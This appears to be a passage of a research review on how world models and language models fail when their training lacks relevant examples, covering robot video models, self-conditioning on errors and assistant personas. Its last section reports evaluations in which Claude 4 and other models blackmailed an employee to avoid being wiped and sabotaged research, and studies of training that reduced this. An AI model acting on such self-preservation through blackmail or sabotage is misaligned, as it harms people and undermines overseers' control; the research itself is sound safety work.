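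Training can also make a model pessimistic. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues labelled every altered sequence as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures used in training, the resulting model was optimistic only 10.3% of the time, compared with 16.9% for CureWM, but its average value for successful actions dropped to 0.147. On the 484 test failures, it was optimistic 57.9% of the time, far more often than CureWM. The method therefore needs to run the altered actions to see which ones fail. Even with correct labels, CureWM increased the share of successes wrongly flagged as failures on the main test from 31% to 38%.

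Xu and colleagues also tried CureWM on a real robot arm that moves a cup, using a video model called Ctrl-World. They checked whether each predicted ending looked more like a recorded success or a recorded failure. When the model had trained only on successes, 27 of its 30 predictions for failing actions looked more like the success, compared with 10 after CureWM. Three people who did not know which model had made each video judged that 8 of 15 predictions showed success before the repair and none did after it. The CureWM model trained on 145 recordings and the comparison model on 31, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference. Repairing the model on the cup task did not clearly help when the robot had to pick up a cube.

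None of this improved control. On LIBERO, the robot completed 96.55% of tasks with CureWM and 96.80% after extra training on the original data alone. In RoboCasa, another simulator of household tasks, a version trained briefly on altered grasps opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 before the training. Cosmos Policy learns actions and predictions in the same network, so recordings of failures can also teach it the failed actions. When Xu and colleagues stopped the network from learning those actions, it opened the drawer in 20 attempts. They also used the predicted values to choose among several action sequences, where less optimism should help most, but found no statistically clear benefit.

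### After a release or an impact

A world model must also predict what happens after an action ends. The evidence here is weaker than for failing actions. Xu and colleagues changed a model's training data and measured the effect, but the studies of aftermaths below tested released models as they were, so they show how the models fail without testing whether missing footage is the cause.

*Foresight at the Event Boundary* (Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues, 2026) used 62 recordings of real falls by a ball, a cube and a spinning top. The researchers cut each recording at release and again at impact, and had six models continue the video from each cut. The prompt described the event that had just happened but not what came next. Annotators checked a balanced sample of 48 continuations per model for each kind of cut. An object counted as moving after an impact if it travelled more than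 half its own size.

| Model | Video received | Object lands after a release | Object moves after an impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 1 frame | 93.8% | 85.4% |
| Veo 3.1 | 1 frame | 93.8% | 81.2% |
| Cosmos-3 | 0.55 seconds | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| PhyWorld | 0.55 seconds | 31.2% | 72.9% |
| MAGI-1 | 0.55 seconds | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | 0.31 seconds | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Cosmos-Predict-2.5 left the object frozen after 72.9% of impacts, and MAGI-1 did so after 63.8%. A frozen object isn't always a mistake, since the cube stayed where it landed in at least one real recording. The releases are clearer evidence, because an unsupported object has to fall, and neither model ever showed one falling and landing.

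Veo and Runway sometimes made a different mistake, which Arriaga Santana and colleagues call *event replay*. After the impact, the video returned to an earlier stage and showed the object being dropped again. This happened in 17 of Veo's impact clips, more than once in several of them, and in 4 of Runway's. The repeated falls probably also count as movement in the last column of the table, which would inflate Veo's score there.

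Released objects also began to fall late in both models' videos, after a median of 0.94 seconds in Veo's and 1.73 seconds in Runway's. The fall itself took about as long as a real one. Arriaga Santana and colleagues caution that the delay may partly reflect the single frame the models received, which doesn't show whether an object in the air has started to move. The same ambiguity may have contributed to the replays. Fifteen people who saw only that frame and a description of the event named the recorded consequence 61% of the time after a release and 47% after an impact.

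Missing footage doesn't obviously explain the frozen objects. People who film a falling ball usually keep recording until it has landed, so ordinary video should contain many examples of what comes next. The two models that froze most often were also small, with 2 billion and 4.5 billion parameters. A better test would train two copies of one model on the same number of clips, one on clips that end at the impact and the other on clips that continue past it.

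### Events that never happen

A model may also leave out a consequence that the prompt explicitly requests. In *PhyRubric*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models captions that stated both a cause and its result, such as someone turning a desk lamp's switch and the lamp lighting up. Before seeing any videos, they listed what a correct video for each caption should show and which visible signs would count as errors. Human annotators then checked 2,433 videos against these lists.

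The most common physical error was a *missing consequence*, which made up 24.0% of violations. In these videos, the cause appears but its effect never follows or comes at the wrong time. In one video of a toy fire engine, the roof lights are on before a finger reaches the button that should start them flashing.

A quarter of all videos never showed the event. Such a video can look physically plausible because little happens in it, so it will score well on a test that measures only plausibility. Chen and colleagues call this a shortcut, but nothing in their study indicates that developers trained the models on such a score, so the models may just have failed to produce the event.

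To avoid rewarding empty videos, Chen and colleagues use a joint score, the share of videos that both match the caption and are physically plausible. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored highest, at 44.2%, while Veo 3.1 scored 36.2% and the best open model 14.9%. The 2-billion-parameter Cosmos-Predict-2.5, which froze so often in the falling test, would have ranked second of the ten models on plausibility alone if empty videos counted, but it ranked eighth on the joint score, with 6.7%.

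Videos that closely matched the caption were physically plausible 74.1% of the time. Most failures therefore came from videos that showed the event incompletely or not at all, rather than from events that broke the laws of physics.

### Changes out of view and chains of events

In a longer video, a model also has to keep track of events off camera. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by turning the camera away during an event and then back. In one scene, a cat is about to jump from the floor onto a bed, so it should be on the bed when the camera returns.

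Lu and colleagues tested 23 models on 9,600 videos. They report that when an object leaves the view and returns, models tend to show it in the state it was in when it left, as if the event had paused. In the cup robot example, if the camera turned away while the arm put the cup on the shelf, such a model would show the cup still in the gripper when the camera turned back.

Only 2,073 of the videos showed the object leaving and returning clearly enough to judge. Models controlled only by a text prompt usually kept the camera on the object, and it came back into view in 1% to 13% of their videos. Models that received earlier footage or a three-dimensional record of the scene brought it back more often. The three that did so most often scored between 0.62 and 0.66 out of 1 for the state of the returned object. These scores average a vision-language model's confidence in its answers to several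 questions, so they are not the share of correct videos.

Changes in place were harder for the models than movements. Gen3C, which brought objects back most often, scored 0.711 when the event moved the object and 0.559 when it changed the object where it stood, for instance by folding it or tipping it over. Gen3C draws on a stored record of the scene, which helps it redraw the object but can't contain a change that happened out of view. Larger models did not reliably do better. In one series, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.62, below the 0.66 of the 1.3-billion-parameter version.

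An aftermath can also consist of several events, each causing the next. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 50 simulated scenes of this kind, including chains of falling dominoes, and gave nine open models the first frame of each. With a prompt that described only the starting scene, the models averaged 0.193 out of 1 on questions about what happened, in what order and with what result. A prompt that described the main chain of events raised the average to 0.325. But the overlap between the generated and simulated motion, measured at matching places and times, rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. Describing the consequences helped the models include the right events more than it helped them show how those events unfold.

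Li and colleagues also changed the starting conditions by removing, moving or resizing an object, or changing its mass. Some models produced nearly the same video as before, even when the change should have altered the outcome. This resembles optimism bias, in which a model predicts the usual result even though the action has changed.

They then examined 90 videos to find where each first went wrong. In 84.4% of them, the first failure was a missing event or an object that did not stay consistent, rather than a later event in the wrong order or with the wrong result. One domino video repeated an earlier stretch of motion, much like Veo's repeated drops. Because most chains broke early, the study can't show how well these models would depict the end of a chain whose earlier steps were correct.

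## Language models that read their own mistakes as evidence

A language model's output becomes part of the text it continues, so a wrong word can affect everything after it. A robot's mistakes also change what it observes next, but a dropped cup looks different from a shelved one, while a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. The people who wrote the training text also often knew things that the text does not show. For example, someone who names the author of a research paper has usually seen the paper. A model that guesses the name produces the same kind of sentence, with no sign that it was a guess.

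### Choosing a box and inferring the prize

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use a game to explain the danger. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and opens it. A model learns from records of many games, which list the box the expert opened and its contents but not what the expert knew. Half of the records show a prize in box 1, half show a prize in box 2, and none show a frog.

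If the model watches an expert open box 1, it should predict a prize. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is in box 1, given that the expert chose it, is

(1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

Each 1/2 is the probability of one of the two arrangements, and the 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that an expert opens box 1 under each arrangement.

Now suppose the model plays. Experts open each box half of the time, so it picks at random, say box 1. If this choice enters the record like any other, the model repeats the calculation above and predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. An expert's choice is a clue, because it depends on where the prize is. The model's choice doesn't. A correct calculation treats it as an *intervention*, a value set from outside that carries no information about its usual causes.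 The model was equally likely to choose box 1 under either arrangement, so the 1 and the 0 both become 1/2:

(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

| Probability that the prize is in box 1 | Choice treated as a clue | Choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model chooses | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After it chooses box 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| After it finds a frog there | undefined | 0 |

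If the choice is an intervention, the frog shows that the prize is in box 2. If the choice is a clue, the formula divides zero by zero, because no expert ever finds a frog. The records don't determine what the model will predict after this undepicted state.

In a longer game, the mistake can sustain itself. An expert plays five slot machines, choosing the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. Suppose the model pulls machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But if the model also counts its own choice as evidence, the choice multiplies the odds by six while the loss divides them by three, and the probability rises to 33%. In Ortega and colleagues' simulations, a model that treated its choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine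 in two of three runs, while one that treated them as interventions came to favour the best machine in all three.

In a conversation, the hidden fact may be what a writer knew or intended. Only the user's words are evidence of it, but a model that simply continues the text treats its own words as evidence too. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a correction to tacos, and returns to cheeseburgers the next time someone asks. They expect the effect to be small when the prompt already makes the hidden fact clear, and large when the prompt leaves it ambiguous.

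This model can match the records perfectly and still go wrong, whereas the *εT*² bound concerns a policy that copies imperfectly. To fix this, Ortega and colleagues let the model act during training and then score the probability it gave to the action an expert would have taken. Recordings alone are not enough in general. As in DAgger, an expert has to respond to the learner's own attempts, and here the expert must also know the hidden fact.

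### What a model learns from its own attempts

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) call the failure in the box game *auto-suggestive delusion*. They define its size as the divergence between two probability distributions over actions, one that takes the hidden fact into account and one that doesn't. The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same.

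They describe a second failure, *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which a model chooses an action as if a less capable player would make the later moves. They measure it by comparing a policy's usual actions with its actions in attempts that succeed, and adding up the divergence over all states.

Their example is a game of three card choices. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win one game in four, so two thirds of winning games start with a heart. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. This matches how the winners played but is a poor strategy, because the model would follow a first diamond with two more and win.

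Training the model on its own winning games corrects this. The share of games that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to an optimal policy in any finite game of this kind, provided the first policy sometimes tries every action.

Douglas and colleagues tested auto-suggestive delusion with a padlock that has 15 switches. They trained a small network on games played by experts who always knew the code. Ten settings were the same in every game, but the other five changed at random, so the network could only guess them. Since no expert ever set a switch wrongly, the network predicted that the lock would open even after its own guesses. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. It learned to predict when it would fail, and the divergence between its predictions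 and the true chance that the lock was open fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training couldn't reveal the five random settings. The researchers did not compare this with an equal amount of extra training on expert games, although those games would not have contained any failures to learn from.

In a second experiment, Douglas and colleagues trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, then had it imitate winners. Two rounds of training on its own games raised its average score (with a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5) against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first. The measure of incoherence did not fall, which the theory allows because it guarantees a decrease only in the long run.

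### Planting errors in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured whether a language model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained the list and the procedure, so the task needed no outside knowledge and no planning. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so one early slip didn't make all later turns wrong.

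Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. Nearly every model got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the first experiment, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had an even chance of completing about 69 turns.

The model's accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them was wrong. Any loss of accuracy by turn 100 with an error-free history must come from length, and any further loss when the same length of history contains errors must come from those errors.

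Models became less accurate both as the number of turns grew and as more of their own earlier errors appeared in the context. The second effect is called *self-conditioning*. Increasing model size largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but did not stop self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell as researchers planted more errors in that history.

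Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped Gemma 3 12B continue for longer. This works in this task because the model needs only the latest total, but it would not work where an early instruction still matters. Dropping old turns both shortens the text and removes errors, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped.

*Thinking models*, also called reasoning models, write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to do so with reinforcement learning. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when their earlier answers were all wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success rather than a likely continuation, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without it. The models' reasoning did not refer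 to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the effect by ignoring those answers rather than by recognising them as wrong.

When Sinha and colleagues merely asked models to reason step by step, the models still got worse as the planted errors increased. Asking models to recheck their totals at every turn had mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context and introduced new arithmetic errors.

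Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed attempts by software agents. They judged that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on the shopping test WebShop, and 48% on the household text game ALFWorld. These judgements are rough. They did not vary the errors in those attempts, and they acknowledge that deciding which steps count as correct is subjective.

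### The same error from a user

A model might fail to correct its own mistake because it doesn't know the right answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) ruled this out by placing the same wrong answer or faulty solution either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued.

Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

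A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than a user's. If it succeeds 80% of the time after a user's error but only 40% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 50%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors ranged from mistakes in simple sums to faulty steps in real model-written solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, but reasoning models had small or negative ones.

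These figures come from planted errors, so they don't measure how often models miss their own natural mistakes. When Tsui presented models with errors they had made and left uncorrected, but as a user's errors, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models could have corrected at least that share, and possibly more, because a model may know enough to correct an error and still miss it both in its own output and in a user's message.

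Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. In ordinary text, "wait" often comes just before a correction, so a model that predicts likely text will tend to write one. Common post-training datasets rarely contain words like "wait". The typical example had none in five of these datasets, compared with 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models.

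Tsui also found that the internal activity of two small models differed between errors in the user's message and errors in the model's reply. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly changed that pattern, so it must work some other way.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. In some trials they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective of these formats raised the model's rate of explicitly rejecting the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only 30 trials. One exception was the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B, which already rejected the claim 77% of the time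 when it appeared only in its own reasoning.

Part of the rise came from repeating the claim separately, and part from the label. The measure counts only corrections that the model states openly. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake, so Chen and colleagues don't claim that the labels improve final answers. An unmentioned mistake is still a problem for someone reading the reasoning.

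### Conversations that take a wrong turn

Users often explain what they want a little at a time, so a model may answer too early. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The 15 models they tested, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average than with the original instructions. When all the pieces came in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original scores, so rewording the instructions was not the main cause of the drop.

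The models often filled in missing details with assumptions, gave a complete answer, and then relied on that answer even after the user supplied the real details. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the rest, keeping 64% and 61% of their scores. Laban and Hayashi suggest that the reasoning models' longer replies contained more assumptions. Reasoning removed self-conditioning on running totals, but it doesn't protect a model from every kind of early mistake.

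Restating everything at the end of the conversation recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss:

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Accuracy on four tasks |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0% |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9% |
| One piece at a time | 59.1% |
| One piece at a time, then all pieces again | 76.6% |

In the last case, the final message contained everything the model needed. The remaining gap of about 14 points from the second row comes from the earlier conversation. That conversation included both the user's messages and GPT-4o's replies, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap the replies caused.

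In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to make predictions in the middle of a conversation that were closer to those it would make without seeing its earlier replies. For the last turn, the training target also drew on the complete instruction. Accuracy with split instructions rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while accuracy with complete ones changed by at most 2.3 points on any task. The earlier replies probably caused part of the original loss in accuracy, though the use of the complete instruction in training may account for some of the gain.

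A model's earlier replies aren't always harmful. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) reran real conversations on four models, including GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5 judge the later answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often preserved or improved the quality of those answers, but omitting the replies lowered it modestly. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data one way and later asked for code to plot it another way. The model copied a setting from its earlier code that caused a bug, but it wrote correct code when it couldn't see the earlier code.

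Newer models still lose accuracy in conversations. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 with users who added or changed requirements, and found relative drops of up to about 30%. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) also reports that frontier models do worse in conversations than on matched single requests. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up, but the automatic judge didn't see evidence from earlier turns, which may have affected the later scores.

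These comparisons change what the user asks for without controlling how many mistakes the model's earlier replies contain, so they don't show whether the newest models self-condition. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it. That explanation would not require earlier errors to have any effect.

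### Imitation or confusion

A model that makes more mistakes after seeing mistakes may be predicting text correctly. Suppose nine in ten people who write out long sums make an error in 1% of steps, and the rest make one in 30% of steps. Before any error appears, the chance of an error in the next step is 3.9%. After an error on the first step, it rises to 23%, because the writer is probably one of the careless 10%. A model that errs at this rate imitates such documents well. But when the model made the first error itself, that error does not make it a careless writer, and the model is wrongly treating its own output as evidence about a hidden author.

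The largest models in Sinha and colleagues' tests remained susceptible to planted errors, which supports this account. If the errors merely confused models, larger models should resist them better, just as they handle length better. The blind spot is also consistent with this account, because post-training examples rarely show an assistant correcting itself, and a user's mistake is weaker evidence that the assistant's next sentence will be wrong than its own mistake is.

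Some errors come from confusion in a noisy context, not from the model reading its own mistakes as evidence. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process 400 ledger entries one at a time. For each entry, the model wrote a line number, added two integers and flagged any code it had seen before. The line number was never wrong in 8,000 steps. When a block of irrelevant text came before each entry, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, although the history contained no planted errors.

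Errors in spotting repeated codes also became more common after step 200, even when Serval counted only steps with no earlier errors of any kind. On one machine, the errors rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These counts are small, and the later part of each run included harder cases, with longer gaps between repeats.

A planted mistake can also persist because the model builds on it. Serval added 10 to the line number in one of the model's own answers, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. But the task required it to continue the count, so each later line correctly added one to the wrong number before it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same problem in software agents that reuse an early wrong result, such as a table with a missing filter. Sinha and colleagues' scoring excludes inherited errors, so their experiment is better evidence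 for imitation than Serval's.

A reliable record outside the model's own output helped with both numbering problems. When Serval put the correct count before every message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps of the planted error. In 200-step runs with irrelevant text, the numbering failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. Neutral text of the same length as the reminder did not help; the numbering failed in 19 runs.

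None of these experiments changed how often errors follow errors in the pretraining text, so they can't confirm that models learned self-conditioning from that text. In the closest data intervention, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on mistakes with corrections, which greatly reduced its blind spot.

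## When no demonstration applies, the model falls back on depicted characters

Some of the characters in pretraining text are AIs. Post-training teaches a model to answer as one particular assistant, but its examples can't cover every situation in which people will use that assistant. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think that when no example applies, a model tends to do what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do.

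### A threatened AI with access to email

The main example is a test in which a model handles email for a fictional organisation. Its instructions give it a strong goal. The model learns from the emails that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him, object through proper channels, or carry on with its work. Claude 4 sometimes chose blackmail, as did models from other companies.

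Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training for other abilities might have had a bad side effect. Or the harmlessness training might have lacked scenes like this one, so that Claude reverted to its *pretraining prior*, meaning what it had learned to expect in pretraining. They now think this gap is largely responsible. On their account, the prompt reads like the opening of a dramatic story about an AI, and the model continues the story. Stories in which the AI simply answers its email and is then shut down are probably rare, because they would be dull.

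Anthropic's harmlessness training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user, without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with. The blackmail test differs on both counts, since it gives the model an email account and no user to talk to.

Kutasov and colleagues also varied the AI's name in a related test, where the model has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave it a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The name would not matter if post-training had taught the network a general rule against sabotage, so some of the good behaviour must be tied to the character called Claude. But the comparison changed the prompt and not the training data, so it can't show where the other characters' behaviour came from.

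In a further experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed the coverage directly. They added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to some conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. The user's messages stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for answering them. When reinforcement learning included these versions, misbehaviour on the tests fell faster. The improvement was small but statistically significant, even though no example showed a model acting on its own. Because the tools and the instructions changed together, either could have caused the improvement.

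### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a wider theory behind this explanation. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines, and so learns to simulate them. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits account for most of an AI assistant's behaviour. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers.

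A simple formula expresses the core of it:

probability of an action in a scene = the sum, over all characters, of (probability of the character in that scene) × (probability that this character takes the action).

Suppose there are only two characters, a conscientious assistant who never blackmails anyone and a scheming AI who blackmails people 60% of the time when threatened. If post-training has cut the schemer's probability to 0.1% in chats but only to 30% in scenes with tools, the model will blackmail Kyle in 18% of trials. If an unfamiliar name raised the schemer's probability to 50%, the rate would rise to 30%. These numbers are invented, and a real network doesn't keep a list of characters. But the formula shows how a model can behave almost perfectly in chats and badly elsewhere without having learned anything new.

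The best evidence for the theory comes from training with surprising side effects. Betley and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues discuss, trained a model to answer simple coding requests with insecure code. In unrelated conversations, the model then expressed a desire to harm people. A person who secretly plants software flaws is more likely than most to be malicious, though the flaws themselves don't imply a desire to harm people. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect when the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then a sign of following instructions. This difference is hard to explain with a theory that considers only the model's outputs.

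Marks and colleagues also give an example of a model borrowing from fiction. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning and stopped mid-sentence, just before naming a secret goal. The model filled in "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories and essays about AIs that take over the world. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. Because the sentence required a secret goal, the example shows what the model draws on to invent one, but it doesn't show that the model already had one.

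Measurements inside networks also support this. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity that strongly controls this kind of broad misbehaviour. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. At one extreme, the network would be like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, it would be what some people call a *shoggoth*, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters to serve a purpose none of them has.

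One experiment counts against the purest version of the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip decided whether the model would be offered a task it favours (heads) or one it avoids (tails). The message stopped before the result, and the network had to complete it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained network typically gave both results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the network's predictions even for text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The theory's supporters can reply that the Assistant's traits carried over into other characters, and Marks and colleagues don't consider the result conclusive.

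Trouble might also come from the plot rather than the character. A network might simulate a sincerely helpful assistant inside a story of gradual corruption, because such stories exist. Kutasov and colleagues describe something closer to this when they compare the blackmail prompt to the start of a drama. The distinction matters to developers because teaching the Assistant better values might not help if the network predicts that the story will turn dark.

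Sometimes a model falls back on something other than a character. Nasr and colleagues found that an assistant asked to repeat one word many times can eventually produce text that resembles raw pretraining data. Claude Opus 4.5, given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, wrote the rest of a computer program in which such a placeholder might appear. Marks and colleagues call this breaking character. A model that reverts to its pretraining prior may therefore produce an ordinary document, and it is likely to produce a depicted AI only when the scene contains one.

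### Stories, correct conduct and stated reasons

If depictions of badly behaved AIs shape the prior, depictions of well-behaved ones should improve it. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training a pretrained network on 14 million tokens of stories written by a language model. In the stories, an AI acts in line with Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories were clearly fictional and not about blackmail or similar temptations. The researchers then trained the network on general conversations to turn it into an assistant. The resulting assistant misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without the stories.

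A larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with many such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories described the AI's decisions from its own point of view, for example how it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure that the psychological detail mattered, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

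These experiments change the training data, but the model trained without the stories received no other documents in their place. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of good conduct in the stories from the effect of training on more text about AI and ethics.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried the obvious fix of training the model on examples of good behavior in scenes like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenes in which an assistant could reach its goal unethically, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant acted ethically. For a second set, they used the same kind of scene but added instructions while generating the answers, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, then removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved correctly in both sets, but discussed its ethical reasons more often in the second.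 In a third set, the user faced the temptation and the assistant gave advice.

The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Correct conduct in similar scenes | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Correct conduct with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
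| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | – | 19% |

Jang and colleagues stopped robots from starting tasks unprompted by adding the examples of holding still that their training had lacked. Claude was trained on 10,000 examples of the right action, but they helped less than they should have if it had lacked only examples. The reasons given for an action mattered more than the action. The persona theory offers an explanation. An assistant that ignores a chance to commit sabotage might be honest, or it might not have noticed the chance, so the transcript is weak evidence of its character. A transcript in which the assistant explains why it refuses is much stronger evidence that it isn't a schemer.

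The final rewrite of the advice supports this reading. In that step, Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution as closely as possible. Leaving out the step raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%, although the unrevised answers already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. Alternatively, the training may have taught the model to write out ethical considerations before acting, and writing them may change the action whatever they imply about character. The models had no separate reasoning step in these experiments, so they could deliberate only in their visible answers.

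Training on scenes like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit, where the model trained on advice had the lowest overall misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like scenes, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Kutasov and colleagues followed some of their models through reinforcement learning and found that the improvements lasted. Even a model without the constitution documents behaved better as this training went on. They take this as evidence that neither their harmlessness training nor their training for other abilities caused the blackmail. It is reasonable evidence about the harmlessness training but weak evidence about the rest, because they chose environments that target harmlessness, so the run didn't include much coding or other task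 training.

### Changing what the pretraining text depicts

Kutasov and colleagues started from networks that were already pretrained. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, so they could change how the pretraining text depicted AIs while keeping the rest nearly the same.

One model learned from ordinary web text. A second learned from the same text without documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines and other non-human beings negatively. These made up about 9% of the pretraining data and were replaced with repeats of other documents. Two more models learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. One model's artificial documents showed AIs misbehaving when the stakes were high, and the other's showed AIs behaving well.

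Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it questions that each described a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

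| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| More badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| More well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

This is the most direct evidence that depictions of AIs affect how a model behaves when it acts as an AI. Adding examples of good behavior had a large effect, even on questions the examples did not match, while adding examples of bad behavior had a small effect that disappeared on those questions. The order of the answers varied, so a model that guessed would score 50%. None of the models strongly preferred to misbehave.

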